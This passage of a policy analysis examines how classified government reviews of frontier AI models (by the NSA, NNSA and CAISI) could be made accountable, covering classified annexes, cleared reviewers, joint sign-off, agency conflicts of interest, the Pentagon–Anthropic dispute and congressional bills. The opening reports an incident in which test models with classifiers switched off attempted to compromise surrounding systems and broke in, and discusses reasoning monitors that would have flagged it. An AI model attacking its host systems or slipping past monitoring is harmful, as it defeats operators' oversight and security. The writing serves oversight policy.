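The incident also shows why "safeguards off" is too vague for the minimum record. OpenAI turned off the classifiers that stop models from attempting high-risk hacking, with good reason, because it was measuring how well the models could hack. But it had less reason to leave out its system for monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Cleared reviewers should list refusals, classifiers, monitoring and isolation separately, and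 keep monitoring and isolation on.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce these attempts more than a hundredfold. A test without them may therefore give a good estimate of what an attacker could do with stolen weights but greatly overestimate the chance of a similar accident in ordinary use.

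### Three ways to bring the parts together

The simplest fix is to publish a safety case with a classified annex. The public part would contain all the claims, the unclassified evidence and most of the minimum record, and the annex would hold the secret tests and results. Outsiders could check the public part and see which claims depend on the annex.

Anthropic has tried something similar with commercial secrets. Its 2025 safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal report that contains details of its threat models and other sensitive material. The published accounts of NNSA and NSA testing don't mention a safety case with a classified annex, so the idea is best treated as a proposal, though an agency could have tried it privately. The main danger of a classified annex is that it could still describe an old model after the developer revises the public part.

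A second fix is to let one cleared reviewer read the whole case. That person could notice that the NNSA tested a different version from the one the developer is releasing, or that two reviews depend on the same vetting process. The reviewer could also confirm publicly that the classified evidence supports the claims that cite it.

OpenAI tried a version of this without classified material after the Hugging Face incident. Three researchers from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the researchers' conclusions. That assurance is useful to readers who can't see the redacted parts.

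But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), while its own investigation traced the agents' first improvised messages to May. A cleared reviewer should therefore be able to choose what to examine. According to The Decoder, METR wants accident investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. The minimum record should include those facts too.

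One reviewer may also be too few, because that person would need to understand nuclear physics, hacking and AI testing, and get separate permission to see each agency's secrets. A small team is more realistic, provided that at least one member reads everything.

The third repair is a joint sign-off, in which a security agency and a civilian safety body both have to approve the top claim. OpenAI has begun using a version of this among its own managers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but calls for structured safety documents before any major run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. According to 卜's Chinese summary of the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a dissenting report on each case and the training team has to answer it. A research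 leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. This tests shared approval in practice, but everyone with a veto works for the same company. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to reach a set level of ability. They left open how to enforce this and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

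A joint sign-off between government bodies would be harder to arrange. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and think many safety engineers would be surprised by the idea of a "national security safety case". It is also unclear which civilian body would sign, since CAISI has no power over releases and the TRAINS Taskforce's announced role does not include approving a developer's whole case.

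| Repair | Main benefit | Main weakness | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public case with a classified annex | Outsiders can criticise everything outside the annex | The two parts may stop matching | Anthropic has used a redacted company report; the classified version is a proposal |
| One cleared reviewer for the whole case | Someone can find contradictions between the parts | Too much depends on one person's skill and access | METR and Redwood did a similar review without classified material |
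| Joint sign-off | Both bodies are responsible for the top claim | Each may check only its own part, or delay the other | OpenAI uses a version internally; the government version is a proposal |

The annex is the best place to start because it needs no new institution. Developers and agencies could agree on the minimum record now and add a cleared reviewer for models whose safety cases depend heavily on secret evidence. A joint sign-off would add much more once a civilian body had the staff to understand the case and the legal power to refuse to sign. Until then, people could easily mistake a security agency's approval for approval of the whole model, even if the agency had checked only the risks from one type of weapon.

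## Checking the reviewers

Outsiders can't check a classified finding, but they can check the organisation that produced it. They can apply these five tests without seeing any secrets:

| Test | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|
| Competence in both weapons and AI testing | Staff with experience of each, and results that other testers have reproduced |
| Separation from people who use or buy the model | Different managers for testing and buying |
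| Protection from political direction | A reporting line set by law, and public reasons when a director leaves |
| Resources | Enough money and staff for the number of models |
| Someone cleared to find errors | A named person or body outside the agency with access to the full record |

A reviewer that fails a test can still reach the right verdict, but the failure suggests which mistakes to expect. For example, an agency with few AI testers will probably underestimate what models can do, while one that takes orders from politicians may treat companies unequally.

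### The National Security Agency

The NSA is well placed to judge hacking ability. Its staff spy on foreign networks and help defend American ones, so they know how real attacks work. It also has secure facilities and far more money than CAISI, although its exact budget is secret. Its skill at testing language models is harder to assess. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it had relied on forms of AI for many years (ExecutiveGov, 2026). But using a model is different from bringing out its full ability, and the NSA has not published an evaluation of its own that other testers could compare with theirs.

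The agency also has two conflicts of interest. Under the June 2026 executive order, it helps set the standard for hacking ability and then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the technical expertise to catch errors. That slightly overstates the problem, since the NSA director must consult the head of CISA, which has its own cybersecurity specialists. But the order doesn't give CISA a right to see the full test record or repeat the test.

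Suppose Heron, an imaginary model, solves 68% of the secret tasks. An official could set the threshold at 65% or 70% after seeing that score, and outsiders wouldn't know. The NSA could guard against this by writing down the threshold before the test, adding a long string of random characters, and publishing a hash of the document. A cleared auditor could later check that the document still matched the hash. Without the random characters, anyone could discover the threshold by hashing likely values until one matched.

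The other conflict is that the NSA wants to use the models it judges. ExecutiveGov links Kosiba's talks with developers to both the voluntary testing programme and the agency's effort to acquire new systems faster. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House also told security agencies in June to form deeper partnerships with AI companies.

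It is hard to predict how this would bias a verdict. Designating a model may give the NSA up to 30 days of early access, which is a reason to designate too many. But an agency that wants a developer's help after the launch has a reason to be lenient. The NSA might also be slow to report a dangerous ability that its own hackers find useful. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the NSA is always too strict or always too lenient.

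A reviewer that uses the models has some advantage, because people who work with a system every day learn tricks that a visiting tester would miss. The June directive also told agencies to use several suppliers, so the NSA should have less reason to please any one of them. The agency could reduce its conflict of interest further by putting testing and buying under different managers and stopping testers from passing on what they learn about a developer's unreleased product. The White House's unpublished framework may already require this.

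### The National Nuclear Security Administration

The NNSA knows more about warhead design than any other civilian agency, and it has tested Claude since 2024. It also has less reason than the NSA to want the abilities it tests for. A model that could design a bomb would be of little use to the NNSA's own physicists, but a model that is good at hacking could be very useful to a spy agency. The NNSA still isn't a fully disinterested reviewer, because it is part of the Energy Department, which had contracts with Anthropic and used its technology.

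The NNSA is more exposed to political direction. When Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, the department had to review its dealings with the company, regardless of what the NNSA's testers thought of Claude. A president could use such an order to interrupt the assessment of one developer's models but not its rivals'.

The NNSA has not named anyone outside the agency who checks its AI tests, but it already has a good way to get a second opinion. Its two main laboratories for nuclear weapons design, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have long reviewed each other's work on American warheads. One could test a model and the other could repeat the test with different questions. They might share a mistaken assumption, but they would probably catch a badly configured model or a marking error.

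### CAISI

CAISI is the most experienced of the three at measuring language models in public. Outsiders could compare its published scores with other testers' results. It borrows weapons specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. It also doesn't need hacking tools for espionage. It is weak in leadership, funding and protection from political pressure.

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre and removed him within days. The only reason a Commerce Department official gave was that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Some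 officials thought the administration's feud with the company led to his removal, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

His past employment was a legitimate concern, since he would have been judging a former employer's models. The usual remedy is for the director to stay out of decisions about that company. Removing him instead, in the middle of a feud and without a public explanation, gave any successor a reason to worry about displeasing the White House.

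Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, lasted three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official indicated the appointment was interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his main job. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

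CAISI has a budget of about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. That is enough to run written tests on many models, but not to run many long laboratory trials or compete with AI companies for staff.

CAISI is also part of the same department as the officials who imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. Fall took part in talks with the company about restoring access to its models, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. His technical knowledge presumably helped, but a developer may be less open with testers if it expects to negotiate with their boss.

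Two anonymous former officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the industry.

Closeness to the White House could also help, because even an independent testing centre protects nobody if it is ignored. Supporters of the change told the AP that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and CAISI could use both. A White House memo on AI threats in June didn't mention CAISI, according to Hindustan Times, and Executive Order 14409 gave its parent body only an advisory role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards security, which favours agencies that already have the president's attention.

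The main problem is that the centre's route to the president would be informal. If a White House aide calls to ask for a milder conclusion, there may be no record of the call and no rule the director can cite to refuse. Congress or the Commerce Secretary could keep most of the benefit by giving the centre a formal route to the president while leaving its technical conclusions to its own staff.

| Test | NSA | NNSA | CAISI |
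|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons expertise | Strong on hacking | Strong on nuclear weapons | Borrowed from other agencies |
| AI testing | Not shown in public | Little shown in public | Strong, with published methods |
| Separation from users and buyers | Weak | Fair | Good, apart from its parent's role in export controls |
| Protection from political direction | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Resources | Large | Large laboratories | About $10 million a year |
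| Cleared outside check of its AI tests | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Congressional committees and inspectors general can demand records from all three, but few of their staff could rerun an AI test.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government may find it hard to assess a company impartially while in a dispute with it, as its quarrel with Anthropic shows. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who is also one of the officials responsible for the classified hacking benchmark, designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label lets the department exclude a supplier from its work.

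The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have reached different results on them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation before her court was "unlawful retaliation". The court permanently blocked it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

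The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because a supplier can be a risk under the Act without a bad motive. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

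On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the request, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the second designation remains in force.

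The appeals ruling matters to misuse reviews because the court treated restrictions built into a model as a possible danger to the buyer, while a misuse reviewer may regard similar restrictions as safeguards. Neither court was deciding whether Claude could help someone build a weapon. The two views of restrictions are compatible in principle, since a model can refuse to help terrorists and still do everything the army asks. In practice, a developer might hesitate to explain its safeguards to one part of the Defense Department if another part could use the explanation against it.

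The order of events is also troubling. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination on 3 March. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were arguing for a rehearing, and an official can announce a sound decision before finishing the paperwork. But a reviewer who worked in that order would be testing a model to justify a verdict someone had already announced.

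Some evidence suggests that the government can keep its quarrels separate from its technical work. The NSA tried out Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude, and CAISI's partnership with the company was continuing in May. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June action against Anthropic's models. But the article blamed personality clashes for that action and partly for the Pentagon dispute as well. If personal dislike can affect access to a product, it could also affect how officials interpret a borderline test result.

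A hacking score is harder to distort than a judgement about what the score means. So when the government is in dispute with a developer, the reviewing agency should test that developer's model on the same tasks as its closest rivals and set the threshold beforehand. Someone who doesn't work for the official in the dispute should then check the result.

### Research centres as outside assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres as assessors, which would provide one such check. The Defense Department would choose the centres, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The federation based its proposal on FedRAMP, a federal programme in which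 outside assessors examine the security of cloud services before the government authorises them.

The centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity projects, and have no financial stake in whether a model becomes "covered". The federation considers the extra time and cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, but the time may be hard to find. If an assessor needs ten of the 30 days, the NSA must either shorten its own tests or let both teams use the model at the same time.

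The proposal does much less to separate testers from buyers. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and it already pays for much of their work. The NSA sponsors the centre on the list that is run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that depends on an agency for future contracts may be reluctant to tell that agency its benchmark is badly designed. The government could reduce this pressure by letting another department choose the assessor, guaranteeing the contract for several years, and sending any disagreement to Congress as well as the NSA.

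The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department. The centre would be less dependent on the Pentagon, but the government would have to build it first. It would also have its own conflict of interest, because its duties would include both promoting American AI products abroad and identifying security risks.

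Under the October proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners". Publishing these would be easier than introducing outside assessors, because the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

### Outside experts and the bird flu papers

The United States has already let outside experts use classified information to advise on dangerous research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, made up largely of scientists from outside the government, whether the journals should publish the papers.

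In December 2011 the board unanimously advised publishing the main conclusions but leaving out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Flu specialists at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 instead favoured full publication after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March. Its members read revised papers, questioned the scientists and received a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They learned that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiments had not died, which his first version had left unclear. They also heard that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous mutations, and that officials had found no practical way to share them only with people who needed them. The board then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's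 after some clarifications. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June.

The episode shows that outsiders can take secret evidence into account and still explain much of their advice in public. Readers learned that a third of the board opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, which they couldn't have learned from the verdict alone. The board also became more willing to publish, so classified review doesn't always lead to more secrecy. It isn't clear how much the briefing contributed to this change, because the board received new scientific evidence at the same meeting.

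The agency that organises a panel can still influence it. The National Institutes of Health managed the board and had funded both experiments. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. A panel on AI should be able to call its own witnesses and ask for new tests. It would also have to work faster than the board, whose two recommendations were more than three months apart. The NSA has a covered model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it.

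### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House may soon change who reviews models. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Its members include Hegseth, and one of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to Hindustan Times. Another vice chair heads the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency.

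The force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects that include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The report is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. As of early December, the force had not publicly recommended who should test models.

Clayton's main public priority has been incident reporting. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said on 17 October that the force was considering making reports mandatory, and cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted incomplete visa applications during testing. Incident reports would also help people check the reviewers. If a model passed a classified review and later caused the kind of harm the review had covered, investigators could ask what the testers had missed.

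The force has the authority to settle disagreements between agencies, but it is poorly placed to act as an independent check because its chair oversees the NSA and one of its members is in a legal dispute with a leading developer. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals for assigning the job by law:

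| Proposal | Who would review models | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, with regulations from the Commerce Department | Introduced in the House on 10 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations licensed by a new Commerce under secretary | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Plan by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Government auditors sent by the Commerce Secretary | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
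| Senator Cantwell's framework | Government testers and independent experts, using NIST standards | Published on 7 October 2026 |

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA's recommendations legal force without removing the agency's conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act divides the work better, because the office that licenses assessors would not do the assessments itself. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But private assessors would need clearances for much of the nuclear work, and they would lose some independence if developers could choose and pay them.

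Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Senate negotiators discussed letting federal courts hear challenges when the government blocks a model. A judge could read classified evidence in private, so a company could contest a finding it couldn't see. Courts would be less help when a reviewer wrongly cleared a model, because its developer would have no reason to sue.

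MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan for independent audits before release, with enough access for testers to do their work. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, which also houses the NNSA. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were pressing for a vote on their AI bill by September 2026.

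None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with other AI bills for a possible vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

Democrats will control both chambers after winning at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto would still take another 40 representatives and 11 senators if everyone votes. Trump said in September that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, so a bill that moved testing away from agencies he directs would probably need many Republican votes.
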